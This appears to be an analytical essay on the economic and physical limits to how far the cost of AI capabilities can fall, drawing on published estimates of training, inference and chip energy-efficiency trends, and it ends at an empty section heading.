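# Physical and economic limits on how far the cost of AI capability can fall

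## What does it mean for an AI capability to get cheaper?

The cost of an AI capability is the money needed to get a system that performs at a given level. For a fixed level of performance, this cost has fallen fast for over a decade. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because computing became cheaper and researchers found methods that needed less of it. Whether such falls can continue indefinitely is an open question. The laws of thermodynamics, the expense of making chips, scarcity, a shortage of training data, or a lack of further improvements in methods might stop them.

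The question matters because cost determines who can develop or use a capability. As costs fall, more actors can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead. Wider access is dangerous if a system at that level could help a novice make a biological weapon. Every company that can afford to build such a system would have to refrain, which is harder to achieve with four hundred companies than with four. If the cost fell without limit, the number of actors able to afford it would keep growing, perhaps until no government could enforce a ban, whereas if the cost levelled off, the number would then grow only as actors got richer. The leaders might use their stronger systems to defend everyone else. Pilz and colleagues find that plausible for cybersecurity but much less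 so for biotechnology, where even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

### Training, inference and scale

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Inference means running the trained network on new inputs. Both take an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps. Researchers call each step a FLOP and the total "compute".

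Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as its size, training data and compute grow together. They explain why money matters so much, since each further step in performance takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one. The research organisation Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), its economic model of AI automation, on this relationship.

### Four different costs

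"What does it cost?" has at least four answers, depending on what the buyer wants to do.

A capability is most expensive to create the first time. The first developer pays for experiments, data generation and models that are never released, as well as the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that final runs took 9.6% of it. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure that looks much lower, putting the compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. But it scaled up from evidence about individual older models such as GPT-3, whereas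 the 2026 paper counted a company's whole research bill, including work that served no particular release. The 2026 figures also measure spending rather than compute, which gives experiments a larger share because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

Reproducing an existing capability is far cheaper than developing it the first time. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, a 600-fold reduction (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, 2026). Both figures cover only the rental of the machines for one run. The $73 excludes what others had already spent on working out how to train such a model.

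Followers can also save by reading papers, hiring people who know the methods, or training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is usually called distillation. Distillation lowers the cost of reproducing a capability, but not the cost of reaching it first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a weak guess that it cuts the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by more for narrow ones. Distillation works less well for smaller models. On a mathematics competition test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, the compute usually reported for a distilled model excludes the compute that went into the stronger model.

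If followers could skip the search altogether, final runs should take up most of their research computing. The share spent on final runs was higher at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but Z.ai's was about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

Running a finished model costs money every time, because each use takes compute. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time (NVIDIA, 2026). The compatible machine listed on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page is a Dell data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips.

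Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, for example, is an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot published its weights for anyone to download. The file is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), which takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Economists call such goods non-rival because one person's use leaves no less for others. Theft has the same effect as publication, and the developer cannot take the weights back in either case.

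A floor under one of these costs is therefore not a floor under the others. Suppose that nobody could ever train a certain dangerous model for less than $10 million. Most people would be unable to train it, but they could still download it once a single developer had published the weights or lost them to a thief, and would then pay only to run it. A floor under running costs limits how many copies an actor can operate at once, but hardly limits who can hold the file. Even if creating a capability for the first time always took billions of dollars in research, followers working from the known recipe would pay much less. Copying does depend on the other costs in that somebody must train a model before anyone can copy it.

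Training and running costs are also partly interchangeable. A developer can train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem, or have it generate many answers and pick the best. In *GATE*, one or two factors of ten in inference compute can replace one factor of ten in training compute. At the less favourable rate, a model trained on 10^30 FLOP and given a hundred times the usual inference compute performs like one trained on 10^31 FLOP. This substitution works only for a few factors of ten, so extra inference cannot fully replace a large training run. Still, a minimum training cost for a capability is somewhat imprecise unless it specifies how much inference the user is willing to buy.

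### What goes into the cost of training

A simple formula splits the cost of a training run into parts that can move separately:

> training cost = (reference compute ÷ algorithmic efficiency) × price per FLOP + data + staff

Reference compute is the number of FLOP that a fixed, older method would need to reach the chosen level. Algorithmic efficiency is that number divided by the FLOP today's method needs, so a method twice as efficient needs half the FLOP. Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is "effective compute", the quantity *GATE* tracks. Using a single factor for efficiency is a simplification, because some improvements grow with scale. In one comparison in Epoch AI's newsletter, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

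The price per FLOP is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of FLOP it performs in an hour. Denain and Wu assume a chip that rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and achieves 15% to 35% of its peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the main phase of training. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Rent is the right price only for someone who can rent chips or has other uses for them after the run. Cottier and colleagues estimate GPT-4's share of the wear on its hardware, plus energy, at $40 million, and the full cost of the hardware at $800 million. Someone refused by every cloud provider would face a cost closer to the larger figure.

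Data and staff are also substantial costs. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of development cost, while energy made up 2% to 6%.

To see what happens when one factor stalls, consider a model that needs 10^25 FLOP with the reference method. At $2 per 10^18 FLOP, the compute costs $20 million. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the price per FLOP halves every two years. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

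| Compute bill | Both improve | Price per FLOP stalls | Algorithms stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| After 4 years | $62,000 | $247,000 | $5 million |
| After 8 years | $190 | $3,000 | $1.25 million |

With both factors improving, the bill reaches $100,000 after 3.7 years. If chips never get any cheaper, it gets there after 4.8 years, and if algorithms never improve, after about 15. A stall in either factor delays the fall, especially a stall in algorithms, which improve faster. But the bill never settles at a minimum, because it is the product of the two factors and keeps shrinking as long as one of them does.

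Data and staff costs are added to the cost of computing. If they stay at $500,000 in the same example, the total after eight years is about $500,000 whether or not chips got cheaper. An added cost that stops falling therefore sets a minimum for the total, while a factor that stops improving only slows the decline as long as the other factor keeps improving. So a claim that progress in chips is about to end, even if true, does not by itself establish a minimum cost of training, and neither does a claim that algorithms are nearly optimal. Establishing a minimum would require both claims to be true, or some added cost to stop falling.

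### Floors and slowdowns

A cost floor is a level below which a cost cannot fall, and some floors are more permanent than others. A physical floor follows from laws of nature and applies to any device. The standard example is the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information, though converting this limit into money requires an energy price. A technological floor applies only to a particular technology, such as CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's chips, and it disappears when a better technology arrives. A market floor comes from scarcity and demand. Chips that are cheap to make can still be expensive to buy because buyers outbid one another for them. *GATE* models a version of this scarcity by making the cost of adding computing capacity rise more than proportionally with the speed of expansion. One reason for this rise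 is that a new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. A market floor can drop when supply catches up, and it can rise again.

A slowdown in falling costs is different from a floor, and the current speed of a fall is poor evidence of where it will end. Suppose one cost starts at $20 million and falls by 20% a year with no floor, while another starts at the same level and halves its distance to a $1 million floor each year. After five years, the cost with the floor is lower, at $1.6 million against $6.6 million. By the fourteenth year, the cost without a floor has fallen below it and continues to fall.

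*GATE* combines both in a single growth model. The cost of a unit of effective compute is one divided by the product of hardware efficiency (FLOP per dollar) and algorithmic efficiency. Each efficiency grows at a rate that depends on research spending and on how much progress has already occurred. If the easy discoveries come first, each further gain takes more research, which economists call fishing out. With constant spending, efficiency then grows more slowly each year, though a larger research budget can speed it up again. Even with constant spending, efficiency eventually passes any given level, so fishing out alone doesn't set a floor on the cost.

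To get one, Epoch AI multiplies the growth rate by a brake:

> brake = (log maximum − log current level) ÷ (log maximum − log starting level)

The brake equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as efficiency nears its maximum. Suppose algorithms could eventually become a million times more efficient than today's, and would triple in efficiency every year without the brake. Once they are a thousand times more efficient, they are halfway to the maximum on a logarithmic scale, so the brake equals one half and efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 3. Reaching that point takes 8.7 years, compared with 6.3 without the brake. Reaching a factor of 250,000 takes about 29 years, compared with 11, and efficiency never quite reaches the full factor of a million, however much anyone spends.

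The cost of effective compute has a minimum only if hardware and algorithms both have limits on how much they can improve. If chips could improve at most another thousandfold and algorithms another millionfold, the minimum would be a billionth of the present cost, and the $20 million compute bill in the earlier example could fall no lower than two cents. Better algorithms raise the output of every existing chip, while better hardware helps only those who buy new chips.

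Separately, *GATE* caps the total quantity of computing the world can do at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, a figure Epoch AI derives from the best efficiency that CMOS could reach and 1% of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. A single training run of 10^25 FLOP would use about one part in twenty trillion of that, so the cap could constrain a whole economy that runs on AI without making one dangerous model more expensive to train.

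The user of *GATE* chooses the maxima for hardware and algorithms. Past growth rates alone cannot determine them, because in the early years growth slows in the same gradual way whether new ideas are getting harder to find or a ceiling is approaching.

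## How fast is the cost falling now?

For buyers who always pick the best-value model, a fixed level of AI performance has recently become 5 to 13 times cheaper each year. The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 6 a year on a central estimate, but the plausible range runs from no fall to a factor of 50. The studies disagree partly because they hold different things constant. Some of the fastest price drops probably also come from sellers accepting lower profits, so those drops are weak evidence of how much the cost of computing has fallen.

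### The price of running a model

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. The simplest way to track progress is to choose a test score and look up the lowest price per token of any model that reaches it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes Stanford figures showing that the price of performance at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of about 19 per year. In 2025, Epoch AI found that prices were falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

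Prices per token became misleading once developers began to sell reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before they answer. A model that is priced at a tenth as much per token but writes twenty times as many tokens costs twice as much to use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. The prices come from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, which tracks AI models and their prices, and run from April 2024 to November 2025. The three tests were GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering).

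For each test, they fitted an equation of this form:

> log(cost of running the test) = constant + a × (rescaled score) + b × (date)

The rescaling stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient b gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer looking for value would ignore the rest.

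| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score (90% interval) | All best-value models | Open-weight only | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 times (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 times (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

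The SWE-bench interval is so wide that it includes an increase in cost. The open-weight column matters because any company with suitable chips can offer the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. To remove the effect of better chips, Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43, which corresponds to a 30% yearly fall in the price of chip performance. They credit the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms. Epoch AI has since estimated that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing by 1.49 instead would give 3.1, so the choice of estimate makes little difference.

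"Algorithms" here means everything left over, including better training data, distillation and any profit margin that the hosting companies gave up. The estimate also depends heavily on using only the best-value models. When the researchers included every open-weight model with GPQA data, the cost fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year before any correction for hardware, and the interval again included an increase. They point out that developers also care about speed and other abilities, so a model can look like poor value on one test and still be a good product.

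A newer measurement by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI shows costs falling somewhat faster. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and they too counted the tokens used. Costs since 2023 fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The quarterly decline was 39% to 43% on games and 50% to 52% on mathematics. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, after correction for guessing, at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, about 725 times less.

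Customers would have to switch to the cheapest model every time to get these savings, and few do. Developers may also train their models for well-known tests. Some of Epoch AI's tests contain random elements that make this harder, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that prices fell faster on the tests without them. Part of the measured decline therefore probably comes from training for the tests.

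While old capabilities get cheaper, the strongest models get more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a test on the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If a given amount of inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, the scores of best-value models improved only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Training costs show the same split. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Getting a capability first therefore costs far more than waiting a year or two for it.

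### Have the cheapest models reached a floor?

The speed of the decline depends strongly on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues divided models into bands by GPQA score and found that costs fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band but only 1.7 in the lowest. The slow decline in the lowest band could mean that cheap models are approaching a minimum cost, or that sellers of old models face too little competition to make them pass on their savings.

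Weak competition poorly explains why prices have fallen more slowly at low performance levels than at high ones. Many of the best-value models at low and medium cost are open-weight, and any host can undercut another's price for those. Yet the same pattern appears among open-weight models alone. If anything, competition seems to have more effect at higher performance levels. Between 40% and 60% on GPQA, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open ones did not, which the researchers interpret as a sign of competition between sellers.

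Emberson and Roodman found a similar pattern when they tracked the cost of reaching a given score over time. Averaged over their five tests, the cost fell 66% a quarter when a model first reached the score and 32% a quarter two years later, though the slowdown was clear on only three tests. They suggest, without testing it, that the first seller can charge extra until rivals arrive. Old capabilities have already lost that premium, so the difference between the bands may be due more to the premium shrinking in the top band than to anything particular to the bottom one.

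The case that prices have reached a floor is also weak, because even in the lowest band they still fell about 40% a year. But better chips alone would lower costs by a factor of 1.4 or 1.5 a year. That leaves a factor of only about 1.2 from algorithms in that band, so algorithmic progress on weak models may have nearly stalled.

There could be a technical reason for this. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the network into parts and switches on only a few of them for each token. Such models do well at moderate and high cost, but conventional models are still the best value at the lowest costs. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that each part needs a minimum size to be useful. If so, this design can offer small models no further savings, though a different technique could still make them cheaper. Developers may also have little financial incentive to make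 the weakest models cheaper, since the median best-value model in the sample ran the whole of GPQA Diamond for $0.08. Price data alone are not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

### Prices per token, per unit of capability and per task

Statistical agencies have long faced a similar problem with computers, which improve while their prices stay roughly the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies the agencies' methods to AI, matching 21,024 posted prices to a single capability number for each model, estimated from 4,605 test scores. The estimate of how fast the cost fell between January 2025 and July 2026 depended on which price Zhu followed.

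The list prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. Sellers sometimes cut the price of an existing model. In 2026, for example, OpenAI made large cuts to the prices of its smaller GPT-5.6 models, according to the newsletter Latent Space. But most progress comes from new models that cost about the same as the ones they outperform, and an index that only compares each model with its own earlier price misses almost all of that progress.

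To capture it, Zhu used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then tracks the price of an unchanged quality:

> log(price per token) = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects show that the price of the same capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from buyers getting more capable models for their money. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price of the same capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

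Zhu's index fell by 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7, far below the factor of 5 to 10 reported by Gundlach and colleagues. One reason is that Zhu's index covers every model on sale, including ones that no careful buyer would choose. This explains only part of the gap, because even the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability in Zhu's data fell in price per token by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. The two studies also cover different months and sets of models. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a related index fell by a factor of 7 a year, and by a factor of about 22 when weighted towards heavily used models.

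The capability scale is another source of uncertainty. Zhu links older and newer models through ten tests and could check nine of them for signs that they treat newer models differently. Six did, which is what would happen if questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated decline from 59% to 32% a year in the version that treats the capability numbers as exact. The estimate can shift even when the ranking doesn't, because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another.

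Most users care about the price of a completed task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. The price per task can rise while the price per token falls if newer models write more. Zhu calculated the yearly change in price per task in three ways and got +36%, +120% and −38%, each with an interval that included both a rise and a fall. The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured the models' token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. About two-thirds of the observations therefore rely on a later measurement. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in the first version of the paper and no longer claims to know the direction of the trend.

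This does not refute the 13-fold yearly decline that Emberson and Roodman found, because Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest options. Good evidence shows that the lowest cost of answering a fixed set of test questions has fallen a great deal. We still don't know whether the typical model now on sale completes a task to a given quality for less than before.

### The compute needed to train a model

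No company posts a price for training a model to a given level, so researchers have to infer how the cost has changed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test climbs along an S-shaped curve as its capability rises relative to the test's difficulty, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

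> capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models built with the same methods at different sizes. Enough data was available for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

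The estimate is sensitive to k because k is in an exponent. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies a fall by a factor of 4 each year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a factor of 20. When k is low, adding compute raises capability only a little, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to methods. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is a factor of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. The central estimate therefore depends on a dozen models from a single company.

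It also covers only improvements in methods. If chips' performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.49 each year, the cost of compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 9 each year, provided that rental prices reflect the chips' improvement.

The spread of a dangerous capability depends on how quickly followers can match an existing model using every available shortcut, including distillation. The central estimate leaves out distilled models, so it measures a slightly different rate. A more direct method is to record the least training compute that any model has needed so far to reach each level of performance, and to fit a line through those records. Ho and colleagues tried this as a check and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but they consider the method unreliable. In a larger sample of models, released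 between March 2023 and September 2025, the factor is 16 a year at the median performance level and nearly 60 in an average that gives more weight to better-documented levels.

Removing two models that may inflate these numbers, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, only lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16. Many researchers believe that both models made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, which would make any competent successor look like a large improvement.

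Noise is a more serious problem. For individual performance levels, the yearly factor ranges from 2 to about 30,000. The method always picks the model with the lowest compute estimate, so one estimate that is far too low can set the trend for a whole level. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for these tests.

Many of the newer models also save training compute by reasoning at length. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, one-eleventh as much as the company's Qwen2.5-72B from seven and a half months earlier, and it performed better. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the same set of tests, which cost about $38 to run instead of $3.40. This tradeoff would help someone who lacks the hardware for a large training run, but it might not suit someone who wants to run thousands of copies.

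Analysts disagree less about specific cases than their headline estimates would imply. For a level of performance that first required 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2025, the analyst behind the higher estimates predicted that the requirement would fall about 20-fold within a year. A leading critic predicted about 13-fold, while warning that such figures overstate real progress. Both predictions are well above the central estimate of 6-fold, but they seem reasonable for followers, who can use distillation and already know that the goal is reachable.

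The cost of reproducing GPT-2 has fallen more slowly. Karpathy did it for $73, about 1/600 of the original cost in 2019, which is a 2.5-fold fall per year from chips and methods together. This rate comes from two actual computing bills, so it doesn't require a model of how capability depends on compute. But two data points cannot show whether the fall was speeding up or slowing down, and few people had a commercial reason to make an obsolete model cheaper. Prices also fell slowly for the weakest models on GPQA.

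### What a few years of prices can show about a floor

These prices put an upper limit on how high a cost floor could be. If OpenAI doesn't sell GPT-5.6 Luna below cost, the minimum cost of answering a GPQA question at that level is at most $0.0004. The minimum computing cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, for someone who has the recipe, is at most $73. Capabilities that no model has reached yet have no such limit.

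It is harder to tell how much further costs can fall. Emberson and Roodman found that the rate of price decline slowed from 66% a quarter to 32% a quarter over two years. If the rate keeps shrinking in the same proportion, as it would under the brake in *GATE*, the price eventually levels off about 20 times below its level at the end of those two years. But if the rate settles at 32% a quarter once the early premium has gone, the price falls by the same factor in just under two more years and then keeps falling. Both scenarios fit the two measured rates, so we can't tell from the slowdown alone which is right.

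A flat stretch is also weak evidence that costs have reached a floor. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, costs barely moved between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhu's index was flat in the first half of 2026 and could drop in the same way, and Zhu warns against using its rate to forecast later months. The three series are also short, with Epoch AI's covering about three years and the other two about a year and a half each.

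Part of the current rate of price decline probably can't last, because sellers can cut their profit margins only to zero before they start losing money. After that, unless sellers accept losses, prices can fall only as fast as production costs. The lower limit on production costs depends on the chips, electricity and arithmetic needed for each token, and list prices don't show how much each contributes.

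## What is the least energy a conventional chip can use?

A chip turns some electricity into heat at every step, and thermodynamics sets a minimum for that heat whenever the chip discards information. At that minimum, the electricity for a very large training run would cost a few cents. Conventional chips will stop improving far short of that minimum. One model puts their likely limit at about 200 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, while a reading of the chip industry's roadmap suggests a limit of only about 8 times. Even at the lower limit, the cost of energy would not keep many actors out.

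### The heat from erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys, the left standing for 0 and the right for 1. Resetting the bit means leaving the particle in the right-hand valley, wherever it started. Someone who knows where the particle is can move it with no net use of energy, because the energy spent pushing it over the ridge comes back as it rolls down the other side. But a computer applies the same push whatever the data. Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest in the same place from both valleys. Frictionless motion can also run backwards, so the reversed push would have to send a particle from one starting point to two different places, which is impossible. A reset therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

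The minimum amount of heat follows in four steps:

1. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states. After the reset it has one.
2. Entropy is k × ln(number of equally likely states), where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The reset lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero.
3. The total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
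4. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Q must therefore be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. A colder chip would release less heat per bit, but even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the chip saved.

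Landauer's argument sets a minimum but doesn't guarantee that any device can reach it. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, tested whether one could, using a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide, floating in water. A laser that jumped rapidly between two points created two wells that could hold the bead. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water to push the bead to one side, and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's path to calculate the heat released, and averaged it over more than 600 cycles. Fast erasures released extra heat, but the average fell towards the Landauer limit as they lengthened the push to tens of seconds. Random kicks from water molecules took some single runs below the limit, but the average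 never fell below it.

The bead ended up in the correct well at most about 95% of the time. By the researchers' formula, erasure with that success rate requires at least about 70% of the full limit, so the result is slightly less close to the minimum than it looks. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a test on tiny magnetic islands, which are closer to real computer memory. The measured heat agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations.

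### From bits to arithmetic

Converting erasures into FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits each operation discards. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, assumes 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. Rounding to 10 erasures per operation gives a maximum of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, three million times Forethought's estimate of about 10^13 for today's chips.

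Ten erasures is probably too few for any circuit resembling today's, because that figure includes only the information lost between the start and end of the operation. A chip builds the operation from many small gates, and most of them lose information too. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possibilities for what the inputs were. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* calculates that this gate must release at least 0.82 kT of heat when its inputs are random, which is equivalent to erasing 1.2 bits. The standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers has 64 AND gates, which alone would erase about 76 bits.

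The true number could also be lower than ten, because predictable data contain little information to lose. DeBenedictis and colleagues analysed an artificial synapse, a memory cell that changes only when it receives something new. In their example, the cell received data in one step out of a hundred, and only one in a hundred of those inputs changed it. The minimum heat per step was 0.0006 kT, over a thousand times less than for erasing a random bit. But a machine can save this energy only if its designers know the pattern in the data and build the hardware around it. Forethought's figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the physical minimum.

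### Why real chips stop short

One reason is thermal noise, the constant jostling of atoms in a warm chip, which can leave a switch in the wrong position if it uses too little energy. In Landauer's analysis, the chance of this is roughly e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy the switch gives up. At the Landauer limit, the chance is one in two, which is too high for computing. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If every transistor switched in every cycle, keeping noise to one error a day would take about 58 kT per switch, or 83 times the Landauer limit.

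Switching faster also takes more energy. The bead took seconds to erase one bit, whereas a transistor switches in about 100 trillionths of a second. Chips switch this fast by abruptly connecting a circuit to the power supply and later draining its charge, which turns nearly all the stored energy into heat. Reversible designs would avoid much of this loss by moving the charge gradually and recovering most of it.

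Much of the energy goes into wires rather than transistors. Sending a signal along a wire requires charging the wire, and the charge needed per centimetre has barely changed since 2007, even as transistors have shrunk. Markov's *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* reports that wires and the repeaters that boost their signals use 30% to 60% of a conventional chip's energy. Fetching data from separate memory chips takes even more energy, about 5 trillionths of a joule per bit, so fetching one 16-bit number uses around 500 times as much energy as one arithmetic operation on it. Chips can reduce the memory energy per operation by using each number many times after fetching it.

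Today's chips run at roughly 0.7 volts. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, because the energy needed to charge a wire depends on the square of the voltage. But a transistor never switches off completely, so it leaks current even when it is off. At room temperature, it takes at least 0.06 volts to change a transistor's current tenfold. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current would then be only four times its "off" current. Low-voltage circuits are also slow, so they leak for longer during each operation. One study found that a multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, while other researchers put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

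### A model of the limit

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, combined these costs in one equation:

> energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the charge a wire stores per volt. The researchers then estimated how far engineers could improve each quantity. They used 4-bit numbers because these need the least energy.

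| Quantity | Range at the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | About 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, to allow for noise |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time; the top of the range adds tenfold overhead |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | From a tenth of today's value up to today's value |
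| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 nanometres today |
| Wires per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | At least one wire for each switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts today |

With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching takes 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP and the wires take 5.5 × 10^-17, which allows about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15. Their estimate is lower because the two energies add up, so a high value for either one is enough to make the total high.

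Most AI training uses numbers more precise than 4-bit. The researchers assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a simple multiplier does, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That lowers the efficiency limit to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12 at its peak, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation on that estimate is a factor of about five in either direction, giving a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

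This estimate depends heavily on the square rule, which is open to question. If energy rose only in proportion to the number of bits, the room for improvement would be about 840-fold. On the other hand, the model includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out traffic to memory, so its limit is too optimistic for real workloads. It also leaves out leakage. Ho and colleagues show that leakage is tiny in modern transistors at ordinary voltages, but acknowledge that it could matter at the lowest voltages in their range. I would be more surprised by a final figure above 1,000 than by one below 40.

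### What the industry's roadmap implies

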